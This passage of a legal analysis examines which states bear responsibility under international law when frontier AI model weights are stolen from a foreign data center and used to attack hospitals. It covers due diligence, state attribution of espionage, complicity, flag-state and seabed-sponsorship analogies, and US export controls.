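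The radio convention is weaker evidence than it may seem. States agreed to that duty in a treaty, which suggests they may not have thought custom already imposed it. Radio interference also travels directly from a transmitter to a receiver, whereas a stolen file does nothing until somebody uses it. ELAC reasons that a duty to prevent harm through the technology of the 1920s should extend to today's technology unless state practice shows otherwise. But normally the state relying on a customary rule has to produce evidence of the practice supporting it.

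Both ELAC and Kreuzer also discuss at length whether lost data or money counts as harm. State D doesn't need that point, because patients' deaths count as harm under any definition. It needs authority that physical harm counts when it is caused through software. ELAC comes closer to this when it argues that a foreseeable risk to life-saving hospital equipment calls for greater diligence, but that argument concerns the state from which the cyber operation originates, which in State D's case is wherever the attackers have their servers.

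A court would probably reject the claim if it applied the Articles exactly as the Commission explained them. It could accept the claim if it treated the Articles as one statement of a wider custom, but it would have to go beyond any existing judgment. The Commission may soon say more, as it took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025. The first report of its special rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, appeared in April 2026. According to UNIDIR, the report proposes to identify elements common to different areas of law, potentially including digital technology.

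### The thief's choice

Even if a court accepted that software can have physical consequences, State D would still have to address the thief's role in causing the harm. The International Law Commission used a stockpile of weapons to explain the kind of link it meant between an activity and its consequences. The Articles cover the danger that the weapons will explode or catch fire by accident, because that danger comes from the stored materials, but they don't cover the weapons' use in war, because keeping weapons does not entail using them.

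The comparison works against State D. Model weights cannot explode, and they have no effect until someone runs them. The danger comes from how people decide to use them, and the Commission treated a decision to use stockpiled weapons as separate from the hazard of storing them.

State D can argue that the example does not cover theft. The Commission mentioned "belligerent use", and other rules govern a government's decision to go to war. It did not discuss thieves walking into a depot with a broken lock. Such a theft is more like an accidental explosion than a decision by the owner to start a war, because in both the theft and the accident the owner carelessly loses control of something dangerous. The Commission also wrote that people can now trace chains of causation better, including "several intermediate links", and that operators must therefore take all necessary steps to prevent harm.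 However, it described the chain as a physical one, which weakens State D's argument.

Kreuzer gives State D more support. He treats the unpredictable behavior of criminals as a particularly relevant risk in cyberspace and argues that the duty to prevent harm can arise before anyone knows of a specific plot. Governments meet this duty largely by passing laws, and legislatures normally address general dangers without knowing who will cause them. Kreuzer accepts that states owe less care when a risk is remote and none when the scenario is far-fetched. On this view, a criminal's choice does not automatically break the causal link between poor security and the harm, but a court would ask how foreseeable that choice was.

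In the running example, it is easy to foresee that someone will try to steal the weights, but harder to foresee what the thief will do with them. A thief might run the model to save money, sell it to a competitor, or use it for fraud. An attack on hospitals is only one possibility, but it is not far-fetched when the thieves are a criminal gang, since ransomware gangs already attack hospitals. State D would also have to prove that this theft led to this attack, which is a separate problem of evidence.

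### Precaution and the right to life

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue for a duty to regulate AI on different grounds. They start from the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. Experts disagree about the probability, but Druzin and colleagues say it is generally agreed to be above zero. They then apply the precautionary principle, under which states should not postpone preventive measures for lack of full scientific certainty when delay may have irreversible consequences.

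The precautionary principle is best known from environmental law, but Druzin and colleagues argue that it has become a general principle of international law and now covers any existential risk to humanity. They connect it to the right to life, which obliges states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. On their argument, governments have a duty to regulate AI development now, without waiting for proof of how likely extinction is.

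A government resisting this argument would probably dispute the step from environmental law to a general principle. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact legal content of precaution. If precaution only guides environmental policy, or only applies where a treaty includes it, the argument needs another basis.

Their article concerns extinction, not the theft of weights. State D could still use part of the argument, since a government with a duty to prevent AI from destroying humanity would presumably have to care who holds the most capable models. But an attack on hospitals is not an extinction risk. The precautionary principle addresses scientific uncertainty, while State D's uncertainty is mainly legal, since nobody doubts that hackers steal files and attack hospitals. A claim based on the right to life also faces the difficulty that the patients live outside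 States A and B.

### Ultrahazardous under domestic law

Some advocates want domestic law to treat frontier AI like the most dangerous industries. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a 2026 model bill for US state legislatures, would declare the development, training and release of a frontier model to be "an abnormally dangerous activity". Under the common law, someone who carries on such an activity must pay for the harm it causes even if they were careful.

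The bill sets a higher threshold of harm than the Prevention Articles. It covers the death of at least 100 people, substantial injury or illness to at least 500, property damage above $1 billion, and significant disruption of critical infrastructure. If ten patients died in State D, the harm would be significant under Article 2 but well below the bill's threshold for deaths. The infrastructure provision might not apply either, because its definitions rely on US law's definition of infrastructure and refer to effects on the state that passes the bill.

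The Future of Life Institute's bill also has no specific provision for stolen weights, although it would make a developer that publishes weights liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years. A victim of a catastrophe caused with stolen weights could rely on the clause that covers "all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier AI model". The developer could answer that the bill lists development, training and release as the dangerous activities, not storage, or that the thief's conduct made the developer's contribution to the harm too remote. The bill would exempt independent cloud providers, so the owner of a data center like the one in State B would usually not have to pay under it.

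An advocacy group's draft bill is not state practice, but if legislatures passed it, State D could cite the laws as some evidence that governments regard frontier AI as hazardous. That still wouldn't show that State A or State B had breached a duty. The bill would make the developer pay regardless of fault because, according to its findings, reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk, whereas due diligence requires only a proper effort. Whether one state can owe another compensation without having done anything wrong is a separate question.

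### If anyone may publish weights, why must anyone guard them?

State A could reply that many companies publish the weights of their models, and governments let them. If State A may let one company publish its weights, it seems strange to say that State A breaks international law when a single thief steals another company's weights.

The Prevention Articles partly answer this objection because they govern lawful activities. The absence of a ban on publishing weights does not mean that a state may let a company publish anything, whatever the danger to other states. If a model could reliably disable hospitals, and State A knowingly let the company publish it, State D might have a claim under the no-harm rule. The objection succeeds only if publication can never breach that rule, and nothing in the Articles supports that.

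The objection is stronger as an argument about custom. Governments have tolerated the publication of many powerful models, and State A could cite this as evidence that they do not believe they have a duty to keep weights from foreigners. State D would have to answer that governments accepted the risks of those particular models, and that allowing the release of a less capable model does not show that they accept a leak of the most capable one.

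Theft can also be worse than publication for practical reasons. A company that publishes a model chooses which one to release and can test it first, while a thief may take a model the company kept private because it was too dangerous. Publication also lets hospitals and security firms study the model and use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. After a secret theft, they may not know they need to prepare.

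That difference may not last long. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open models trail the best models by about four months. A thief who takes a frontier model on the day of its release therefore has roughly four months before a comparable model is free to download. That advantage grows to about six months if the theft happens two months before release, and shrinks to about one month if it happens three months after.

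These are rough figures. Open models may take longer to catch up in a particular skill such as hacking, and their developers may decide not to publish a model capable of attacking hospitals. The stolen copy could then remain unusually dangerous for years. But if open models do catch up, State D's claim becomes much weaker. An attack a month after the theft may have been impossible without the stolen weights, whereas a year later State A can argue that the attackers could have downloaded an equally capable model.

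A sensible duty would therefore require the strongest security for the most capable models, especially before release, and would relax as comparable open models appeared. Governments would then not have to require protection for every old model forever. This fits the International Law Commission's view that an activity's risk can change while the activity continues. The difficulty is that foreign intelligence services have the most reason to steal a model during the months when its theft would be most dangerous.

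## What changes when a foreign intelligence service is the thief?

If State C's intelligence service steals the weights, State D can blame State C, which looks guiltier than State A or State B. State D may be able to prove that the thieves worked for State C, but it will find it harder to name the rule that the theft broke, because governments have never agreed that spying is illegal. State A can also now say that a foreign power robbed one of its companies and that State D should complain to that power instead.

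### When the thief's act counts as State C's

Under Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs. An intelligence service is an organ, even if State C's domestic law gives it some other status. An officer's rank makes no difference, and under Article 7 State C is responsible even if he exceeds his orders, provided he acts in an official capacity. State C is therefore responsible when an officer breaks into the company's servers from his desk or takes a job at the company under a false name.

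Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that domestic law empowers to exercise governmental authority. If a railway company has police powers, for example, the state is responsible for how the company uses those powers but not for its ticket sales. If State C's law gave a private security firm the power to collect foreign intelligence, State C would be responsible for a theft the firm committed in that role, even if nobody had ordered it to steal from this particular company. Owning the firm would not by itself make State C responsible.

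An intelligence service that wants to avoid direct involvement may use private individuals to steal the weights. Article 8 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility attributes their conduct to a state if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Kubo Mačák, an international lawyer who has applied the article to cyber operations, argues that instructions, direction and control are three separate tests, so meeting any one of them would be enough to attribute the theft to the state.

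The leading case on control is *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). In the early 1980s the United States financed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The CIA also ran its own attacks on Nicaraguan ports and oil installations, using Latin American operatives. Although nobody proved that American military personnel took a direct part, the International Court of Justice attributed seven of the ten incidents it listed to the United States, because American agents had helped plan, direct and support them. It did not attribute an air raid on Managua's airport to the United States. According to a press report, a rebel group had bought the plane from the CIA, but there was no evidence that the CIA had planned the raid.

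However, the court refused to treat everything the contras did as an American act. According to press reports the court cited, the force grew from 500 men to 12,000 in about two years once American aid arrived. But for the contras' acts to count as American, the United States would have needed "effective control" of the operations in which they committed the alleged violations.

Suppose State C's intelligence service hires a hacking firm as a contractor. If an officer names the AI company and asks for the weights, the firm acts on State C's instructions and the theft is attributable to State C. If the service pays a retainer, supplies hacking tools and buys whatever files the firm brings back, the arrangement looks more like US support for the contras, and State D would need evidence that State C directed or controlled this particular break-in. This is an obvious weakness of the test, because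 a service that wants to avoid responsibility will prefer the looser arrangement. In *Tadić* (1999), the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a test that is easier to meet, "overall control" of an armed group, but the ICJ declined in 2007 to use it for attributing conduct to states.

A recruited employee raises the same issue. An engineer who copies the weights because his handler asked for them acts on State C's instructions. If he takes them on his own initiative and then looks for a buyer, the theft is his own, even if State C buys the copy. The case is harder if State C has paid the engineer for months for office gossip and one day he hands over the weights unasked. When an agent exceeds his instructions, the International Law Commission would ask whether the act was incidental to his mission or clearly went beyond it. Handing over the weights looks incidental to a mission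 to pass on any technical secret he can reach, but not to a mission to report on who is leaving the company.

State C could also become responsible for the theft afterwards. Under Article 11, a state is responsible for private conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own. Iran did this in 1979, when its leaders endorsed the students' occupation of the US embassy in Tehran and decided to keep the hostages. Approval alone isn't enough, and the adoption must be clear and unequivocal. A service that secretly buys stolen weights and denies having them has probably not adopted the theft.

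### Looking for the rule the theft broke

Copying the weights is almost certainly a crime in State B, but that does not make it a breach of international law. According to *Cyber espionage*, a report from the Danish Institute for International Studies, international law does not explicitly prohibit cyber espionage, though spying states must respect general principles such as sovereignty and non-intervention. Governments have little interest in clarifying the law. *The Legality of Espionage in Peacetime* (Najem and Aljahani, 2025) observes that states regard their own intelligence work as necessary for national security and condemn other countries' spying as interference.

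The commercial value of the weights adds little to the case that stealing them violates international law. CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage* finds no general ban on economic cyber espionage. Several scholars think general international law treats it like any other cyber espionage, and the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* takes the same view. Lawyers also disagree about whether TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, protects trade secrets from a foreign government's spies.

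The method of theft may matter more. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 09*, a diplomat carries out economic espionage from his country's embassy, using its equipment, and the host country may be able to claim a breach of diplomatic law. State B could make the same claim if State C's officer worked from an embassy in State B, though hackers can usually work from their own country.

That leaves sovereignty, a state's exclusive authority over its own territory. Governments disagree about whether a foreign state violates it by entering a computer there without damaging anything. Kurosaki (2026), a Japanese professor of international law who has represented his government in negotiations, describes the main positions in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*. The table applies them to the running example, assuming that State C carries out both the theft and the attack on the hospitals.

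| Position on sovereignty | Who holds it | Copying the weights in State B | Disabling hospital systems in State D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorized access by a foreign state violates it | France, the African Union | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| A violation requires physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with government functions | Most Western and like-minded states, including Japan | Probably lawful | Unlawful |
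| Sovereignty is not yet a separate rule in cyberspace, but the ban on coercive intervention applies | United Kingdom | Probably lawful | Unlawful if coercive |
| No commitment either way | United States | Unclear | Unlawful "in certain circumstances" |

The African Union's position applies especially well to the theft of model weights. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) explains that the Union considers spying on data stored on a state's servers a violation of that state's sovereignty, whether or not any harm follows. Austria has extended this view to industrial espionage.

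Kurosaki argues that the strict view is becoming customary law, and the African Union's 55 members give it weight. But by 2025 only 33 states, plus the African Union and the European Union, had issued positions on international law in cyberspace, according to ComplexDiscovery's *University of Exeter and CCDCOE Publish Cyber Law Handbook Guiding Nation States*. Several of those states reject the strict view or avoid the question.

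How governments react to hacking is also evidence against a strict rule. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes the 2014 attack on the Sands Casino in the United States, which Iran was suspected of carrying out. The attackers wiped hard drives and permanently erased a vast amount of data, but the United States treated the attack as a crime and did not call it a violation of international law. In 2015, hackers took the background-investigation records of more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management. US officials suspected China, and a former head of the CIA and NSA called the theft "honorable espionage work", as Kurosaki recounts.

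Kurosaki answers that violations don't erase a rule if the violator denies what it did. The *Nicaragua* judgment supports him, since a state that denies an act has not claimed a right to do it. But in these two examples, even the states that suffered the intrusions didn't call them unlawful, so the intruder's denial is weak evidence that the law forbids them.

Even under the strict rule, State C wrongs State B, where the servers are. State A could complain on the same basis only if the hackers also entered computers on its territory, such as those at the company's head office. The theft violates no sovereign right of State D, but State D has a strong claim against State C over the hospitals, where most of the competing positions lead to the same result.

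### The promises of 2015

Governments have tried once to separate commercial theft from ordinary spying. In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property, including trade secrets, to give its own companies a competitive advantage. That November, G20 leaders endorsed nearly the same commitment for all members.

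If State C were a G20 member, it would break this promise by stealing the weights for its own AI companies. The promise would not apply if it wanted the model for its army or its codebreakers. This distinction is hard to enforce because the same model can write software for a company and look for flaws in a foreign power grid.

Both texts are political commitments, not treaties. Chinese intrusions into American companies seemed to decline at first, though the decline had begun before the announcement. In December 2018 the United States charged two Chinese nationals over a long hacking campaign that it linked to China's Ministry of State Security. The United States accused China of breaking the 2015 commitment, and the United Kingdom made a similar accusation. China denied the accusations.

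State A could quote the promises in a protest, which would embarrass a government that had made them. But the promises may weaken any argument by State A that customary law already bans commercial cyber theft. Governments would have had less need to negotiate a promise if they thought the law already banned such theft, and those that believed China had broken its promise complained mainly of a broken commitment.

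### Why an AI power might want a stricter rule

A loose rule on sovereignty has always suited countries with capable intelligence services. Kurosaki argues that AI changes this, because the countries with the most capable services also have valuable models to lose. The United States briefly imposed export controls on advanced model weights, citing national security, before rescinding the rule in May 2025. The United Kingdom calls AI computing infrastructure a critical strategic asset. Yet both countries have avoided the legal position that would most clearly make the theft of weights unlawful.

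State A's options for responding depend on whether the theft violated its sovereignty. If it did, State A could take countermeasures against State C. If the theft was lawful, State A can use only measures that are lawful anyway, such as sanctions or expelling diplomats. Its allies can impose sanctions too, but Kurosaki points out that a stronger collective response would need a shared finding that State C broke international law, and separate national measures don't provide one.

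Kurosaki also thinks stolen weights differ from stolen personnel files. The files gave the thief information about the United States, whereas a copy of a model gives the thief the capability itself. Some scholars would treat an intrusion as a violation only if the harm is more than trivial, and Kurosaki suggests that export controls on weights are evidence that stealing them meets that threshold. The American controls are weaker evidence now that the government has withdrawn them, although withdrawing them doesn't mean it considers theft harmless.

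More governments may soon have to decide whether to accept the strict rule. Kurosaki cites a count of nearly 130 national initiatives, in more than 50 countries, to build AI without foreign control. Governments that have already taken a position may also revise it, as ComplexDiscovery reports Estonia plans to do. A government that accepted the rule would gain a better legal case after a theft and perhaps some deterrence, but it would also condemn its own spying on foreign AI projects, which may be how it learns that a rival has built something dangerous. Kurosaki does not go so far as to recommend that the United States accept that tradeoff.

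A stricter rule could also weaken State A's position in its dispute with State D. A government that calls weights a national security asset has admitted that it knows what their loss could mean. It would then be less convincing if it told State D that guarding them was the company's responsibility.

### State A is a victim and may still be at fault

State A can demand reparation from State C for the theft and still owe reparation to State D, because a victim of theft can also be at fault for failing to guard against it. Whether State A owes State D anything depends on how far State C's conduct shifts responsibility for what followed from State A to State C.

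State A would begin with the rule that each state answers for its own wrongs. State C's officials decided to steal the model, and State C or someone else then decided to attack the hospitals. State A could add that tribunals do not compensate damage that is too remote from the wrong. They may ask whether the damage was direct, foreseeable, or of the kind the broken rule was meant to prevent. The Commission's stockpile example, which excludes the use of stored weapons in war, helps State A more here than in the first variant, because a government has chosen to use the dangerous thing.

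State D would reply by citing *Corfu Channel*, in which Albania had to pay Britain's claim in full for damage from mines it was not shown to have laid. The International Law Commission later attributed the damage to both a third state's laying of the mines and Albania's failure to warn of them. It added that tribunals do not normally reduce compensation because another party contributed to the damage, unless that party is the claimant. The Tehran case supports the same argument, since Iran was already responsible for failing to protect the embassy before it adopted the students' conduct.

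These cases show that another government's wrongdoing does not automatically excuse State A, but not that State A is responsible. Albania failed to warn ships that were already approaching the mines, whereas State A's failure came much earlier, when it could not have known which hospitals were in danger.

Still, a government could foresee roughly this sequence. The United States and the United Kingdom blamed North Korea for WannaCry, so State A can't plausibly claim that nobody imagined a state misusing a powerful hacking tool that another country had failed to protect. How foreseeable the attack was also depends on the record of State C's intelligence service. One known for quiet intelligence gathering is less likely to disable hospitals than one known for destructive attacks.

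### Can losing to the best spies be a breach?

State A's simplest defense is that nobody could have stopped State C. Since State A only had to make a proper effort to prevent the theft, the loss of the weights does not by itself prove a breach.

Intelligence agencies have limited budgets, and even a skilled one has no reason to use its best tools when a stolen password will get it in. State D should therefore ask how State C got in. If the company had SL2 defenses and State C used a method that SL3 defenses would have stopped, the skill of State C's best hackers is irrelevant.

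In the *Bosnia v. Serbia* genocide case, the ICJ held that a state can breach a duty to prevent even if its best efforts would have failed. The court was not setting a general rule, but the same reasoning suits any obligation of conduct. State A could therefore be in breach even if it is right to argue that State C would simply have tried harder. Whether State D could recover compensation for deaths that better security might not have prevented is a separate matter.

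The government's own work also matters more when the thief is a state. A company can hire guards and encrypt its files, but it doesn't normally know which foreign service is recruiting its engineers, while State A's counterintelligence agency might. If the agency learned that State C had recruited an engineer and said nothing while he kept his access to the weights, State D could point to a specific failure by State A's officials. That would be a much stronger claim than that State A regulated the AI industry too lightly.

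A state can breach its duty by failing to stop one of the world's best intelligence services, but mainly when the service used an ordinary method or the government ignored a specific warning. If State A required strong security and shared what it knew, but a top-priority operation still succeeded, State D would have little basis for a complaint.

### When State C passes the model on

State C may share the stolen model with an ally, State E, whose hackers then attack the hospitals. Under Article 16, a state is responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act if it knew the circumstances and the act would also have been wrongful if the helping state had committed it. The help must have contributed significantly to the act, but need not have been essential. State D would have to show that State C knew what State E was planning. Knowing only that the model was good at hacking would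 probably not be enough.

Lawyers disagree about whether State C must also have wanted the attack. Article 16 mentions only knowledge, while the Commission's commentary requires that a state give the help with a view to facilitating the wrongful act. Just Security, a law and policy website, discusses an argument that the two standards are closer than they look. It also doubts that help is closely enough connected to a violation if it merely frees up the recipient's resources. The connection is clear if State E used the model to plan the attack, but State C's help was probably too indirect if State E's health ministry used the model to answer letters and the savings paid for more hackers. An international court might also refuse to rule on State C's complicity if State E did not take part in the case.

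State D can't use Article 16 to hold State A complicit for being careless. State A failed to regulate a company, but it did not give State C aid with a view to an attack on hospitals, and it probably didn't know about the attack.

The text of Article 16 also covers only help to another state, so State D needs another legal basis if State C gives the model to a militia or a criminal gang. Just Security has examined whether the rule can extend to states that assist organized armed groups. State D could also rely on Article 8 if State C directed the attack, or base its claim on State C's own support for the group. In *Nicaragua*, the court held the United States responsible for supporting the contras without attributing all of their acts to the United States.

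Finally, State C may lose its copy of the model to criminals. Its own service held the copy, so it can't blame a private company's security, and it knew the weights were valuable enough to steal. The no-harm rule, if it covers weights, would require State C to guard the copy with care. The doubts that CCDCOE's lawyers raised about leaked government hacking tools would apply here too. But State D could object that State C let criminals take the copy without having to prove that the original theft was illegal.

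## Which state owes the duty when the weights sit in a foreign data center?

In the running example, the company's managers work in State A, but the thieves took the copy from a data center in State B. Both states can owe a duty for that copy, because the no-harm rule covers activities under a state's jurisdiction or control, which is broader than activities on its territory. State A can tell State D that the theft happened abroad, and State B can say that a foreign company owned the weights and decided how to protect them, but if both excuses worked, no government would have had to protect the copy. Each state's duty depends largely on what it has the power to do.

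### What each government can do

Territory is the simplest link between a state and a risk. The data center stands in State B, so State B can send inspectors into the building, refuse the operator a license, and prosecute a technician who takes a bribe. It can do so without anyone's permission, even if the owner is foreign.

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over people, companies and events. It covers the state's own territory, but State A can also make rules for a company incorporated there when that company acts abroad. Enforcing those rules is harder, because State A can't send inspectors to the data center unless State B agrees. It can still order the directors to encrypt every copy of the weights, wherever it is, and fine the company at home if they refuse.

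A state that controls a place can owe duties there even without legal title. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the ICJ held South Africa accountable for its acts there because it physically controlled the territory, although its presence was illegal. State A would similarly owe the duty if its army ran the data center, but control rarely adds a separate basis for the duty when the data center is private. A parent company in State A may control a subsidiary in State B, but State A's own link is still its jurisdiction over the parent. Outside a state's territory, Rule 6 of the *Tallinn Manual* likewise covers only infrastructure under *governmental* control.

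If State A's law treats sending weights abroad as an export, State A can also block the transfer or permit it only to sites with strong security. This gives State A influence over a data center its inspectors can't enter, but it loses most of that influence once the copy has arrived.

### Can both states owe the duty at once?

State A's best argument against a shared duty is the International Law Commission's commentary on the Prevention Articles. The commentary treats territory as the dominant basis for jurisdiction and gives priority to the territorial state when two jurisdictions compete over an activity. On that reading, State B alone owes the duty to protect weights stored in its territory.

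State D can answer that both states can exercise jurisdiction here without conflict. State B's inspectors can check the locks while State A's regulator checks who has administrator passwords. The company also does part of the risky activity in State A, where its managers decide who may use the weights and how to encrypt them. If thieves got in with a password they stole from a manager at headquarters, it would be odd to treat the failure as State B's alone.

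The *Bosnia v. Serbia* judgment supports dividing the duty according to each state's means of preventing the theft. The ICJ held that a state's duty to prevent genocide depends on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit it, including through political and other links, and that the duty extends beyond its borders. State A has a great deal of influence over a company it can fine or close. A careless AI company is very different from an army committing genocide, though, so State D could use the court's reasoning only by analogy.

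### Ships, seabed miners and multinationals

Ships are the oldest example of a state having duties for private property outside its territory. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a state to exercise effective jurisdiction and control over ships flying its flag, wherever they are. In 2013, a group of West African states asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea about foreign boats fishing illegally in their waters. The tribunal advised in 2015 that the coastal state has the primary responsibility for preventing illegal fishing in its waters, but that the flag state must still take care that its boats don't fish there illegally.

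The analogy fits the running example well. State B corresponds to the coastal state and State A to the flag state, and State B's larger role does not release State A from its own duty. The analogy is weaker in that a flag is a formal link, which a state grants by registering the ship, and model weights have no such registration. The 2015 opinion also rested on a treaty that gives flag states express duties.

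The law on deep-sea mining offers more detailed guidance. The seabed beyond national waters belongs to no state, and a company may mine there only if a state sponsors it. In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber explained what sponsoring states owe. A company needs sponsorship from its state of nationality, and also from any other state that effectively controls it or whose nationals do.

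Sponsoring states must "ensure" that the company follows the rules. The ITLOS chamber read this as an obligation of conduct. It reasoned that treaties use the word because making a state liable for everything its companies do would be unreasonable, but letting it simply answer that private conduct isn't its own would be unsatisfactory. State D is complaining about the second outcome.

The chamber also held that the sponsoring state needs laws, regulations and administrative measures, not just a contract with the company, because outsiders may never see a contract and can't invoke it against the state. This reasoning would count against State A if its only precaution were a private security agreement with its leading developer.

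The chamber refused to give developing states lighter duties, because companies from rich countries could then set up in poorer ones to escape regulation, creating what it called sponsoring states "of convenience". It did accept that the duty to take precautions may be stricter for states with more scientific knowledge and technical capability. Applied to data centers, the chamber's reasoning would not excuse State B just because it is poor or has no experts in securing weights. State B could still ask State A for help or decline to host the most dangerous models.

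Companies move to avoid rules. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, reports that spyware vendors systematically set up subsidiaries in other countries to avoid export controls. The Israeli vendor QuaDream, for example, used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach the European market. A frontier developer can't move a large data center as easily as a spyware firm can open an office, but it can choose which country to build its next data center in.

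The chamber concluded that states sponsoring the same miner are jointly and severally liable, so a claimant can recover the whole loss from any of them. State D would benefit from that rule, since it could claim everything from whichever of State A and State B was richer. But the chamber drew the rule from the mining treaty, and it also said that a claimant must prove that the sponsor's failure caused the damage.

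The main difficulty with the analogy is that sponsorship is a deliberate act. The chamber noted that nationality and control are not sufficient by themselves under the treaty, which also requires a decision to sponsor. State A made no such decision if the company only incorporated there. State A came closer if it licensed the company to send the weights to State B, and State B came closer if it approved the data center.

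State A's position is most like that of a multinational's home state, but this is also the comparison with the least law to support State D. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) state that human rights law does not generally require states to regulate what their companies do abroad, though it does not generally forbid them to. Some UN human rights bodies have since interpreted states' duties more broadly. State D would have to argue that the no-harm rule is stricter than human rights law, at least when decisions made at headquarters create the danger.

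### The American attempt to control weights abroad

The United States came close to requiring licenses to move model weights. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* describes it as the first export control on model weights.

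The rule covered the unpublished, or "closed", weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), exporters would have needed a license to send these weights to any country, and BIS would have started from a presumption of denial. The rule also reached some closed models that foreign companies trained abroad, because the companies used chips made with American technology. Mondaq's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* adds that the rule covered transfers within a foreign country as well as exports to one. A company that had lawfully sent weights to State B could therefore have needed another license to pass them to someone else there.

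This was to take effect in practice on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The rule formally remained in place until November 19, 2026, when BIS removed most of it, including the entry for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

The replacement rule controls chips. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides computing power above a set threshold to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This applies to data centers anywhere in the world. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also apply to chips already in a foreign data center if the operator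 later takes on such a customer.

According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the new rule. It is meant to stop restricted companies from renting computing power they can't buy, and it does little about stolen weights. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a TechCrunch estimate that the threshold is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 750 of them hold about 60 terabytes. A thief could run a model of a few terabytes on a small fraction of that memory, and the rule would not require a license if the thief's company were based in an unrestricted country.

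Still, the rule shows how much a developer's state can do abroad when its companies supply the hardware. If a foreign data center won't adequately identify its customers, the American supplier is presumed to know of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS could similarly require foreign operators to meet SL3 security before they receive chips. If State A had the same leverage over State B's data center, it would struggle to argue that it had no means of protecting the weights.

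State A might reply that its domestic law gives it no such power. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has it. BIS had earlier advised that its export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. The bill has not passed. But under international law a state can't justify a breach by pointing to a gap in its own statutes, so State A would have to explain why its legislature didn't act.

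None of this is good evidence that the United States thinks it owes other countries protection from stolen weights. BIS justified the 2025 rule on grounds of American national security and foreign policy. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) promised to work with foreign governments on security standards, but in the same passage said the world's AI should run on "American rails". The United States abandoned the control on weights without suggesting that international law required a replacement.

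### Agreements between the two governments

State A has no inspectors in State B, but it can negotiate for access. The United States has made AI agreements with two Gulf states that host large data centers. When it announced a partnership with the United Arab Emirates in May 2025, it said that the Emirates would align their national security rules with American ones and prevent the diversion of American technology. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved advanced chips for the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

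Diversion means chips or access reaching someone who shouldn't have them, so a promise to prevent it only partly overlaps with a promise to guard weights. An operator could account for every chip and still leave a server open to hackers. An agreement written for weights would need to specify a security level, give State A's inspectors access, and settle who investigates a break-in.

Such an agreement would give State A more power over the site and probably more responsibility for it. It could not reduce what either state owes State D, because a treaty does not bind a state that never joined it. If State A and State B agreed that State B alone would answer for thefts, that might decide which of them ultimately paid compensation, but State D could ignore the agreement.

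A more radical arrangement is the data embassy, a set of servers in one country that another country keeps under its own law. Estonia stores copies of important government data in a data embassy in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter it without Estonia's consent. In 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would extend this arrangement to commercial data centers, so that a foreign state's law could govern private customers' data held in Saudi Arabia.

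If State B gave the data center this status, its inspectors could no longer check the servers, and most of the duty would shift to State A. State B would still have to police the area around the data center and respond to a break-in. Similarly, an ordinary embassy is off limits to the host's police, but the host must protect it from intruders, as Iran failed to do in 1979. Each government might wrongly assume that the other was watching the network cables.

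### Using the cloud companies

Governments have few officials who know how to protect weights, while cloud companies employ many people who do. Julian Luo's *From Compute to Coercion* (2026) proposes that states meet their duties of diligence by regulating the companies that provide computing power. The paper covers AI used for influence operations, cyber operations and surveillance that do not amount to a use of force. Where a duty applies, the state owes it, and Luo does not claim that cloud companies themselves owe a general duty under international law.

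Luo would base a provider's obligations on the severity and likelihood of the harm, the provider's knowledge, control, and resources, and its leverage over the customer. The provider might have to identify customers, keep records, report defined high-risk activity, and in some cases suspend access. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had proposed customer checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), because the United States at the time restricted exports of AI chips but not remote access to them.

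These checks would help mainly after weights are stolen. A criminal gang without its own chips has to rent some to run the model, and a provider that checks identities might turn it away or at least keep records that investigators can use. But a gang could rent under a false name, and an intelligence service probably has its own hardware.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) come closer to the problem of preventing theft in *Governing Through the Cloud*, arguing that providers should secure AI systems as well as keep records, verify compliance and help enforce the rules. This suits State B, which can impose all of these duties on one operator through a license. It works less well when the developer owns the data center, because the company would be checking itself. State B would then need its own inspectors or an independent auditor.

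### Who does what in the running example

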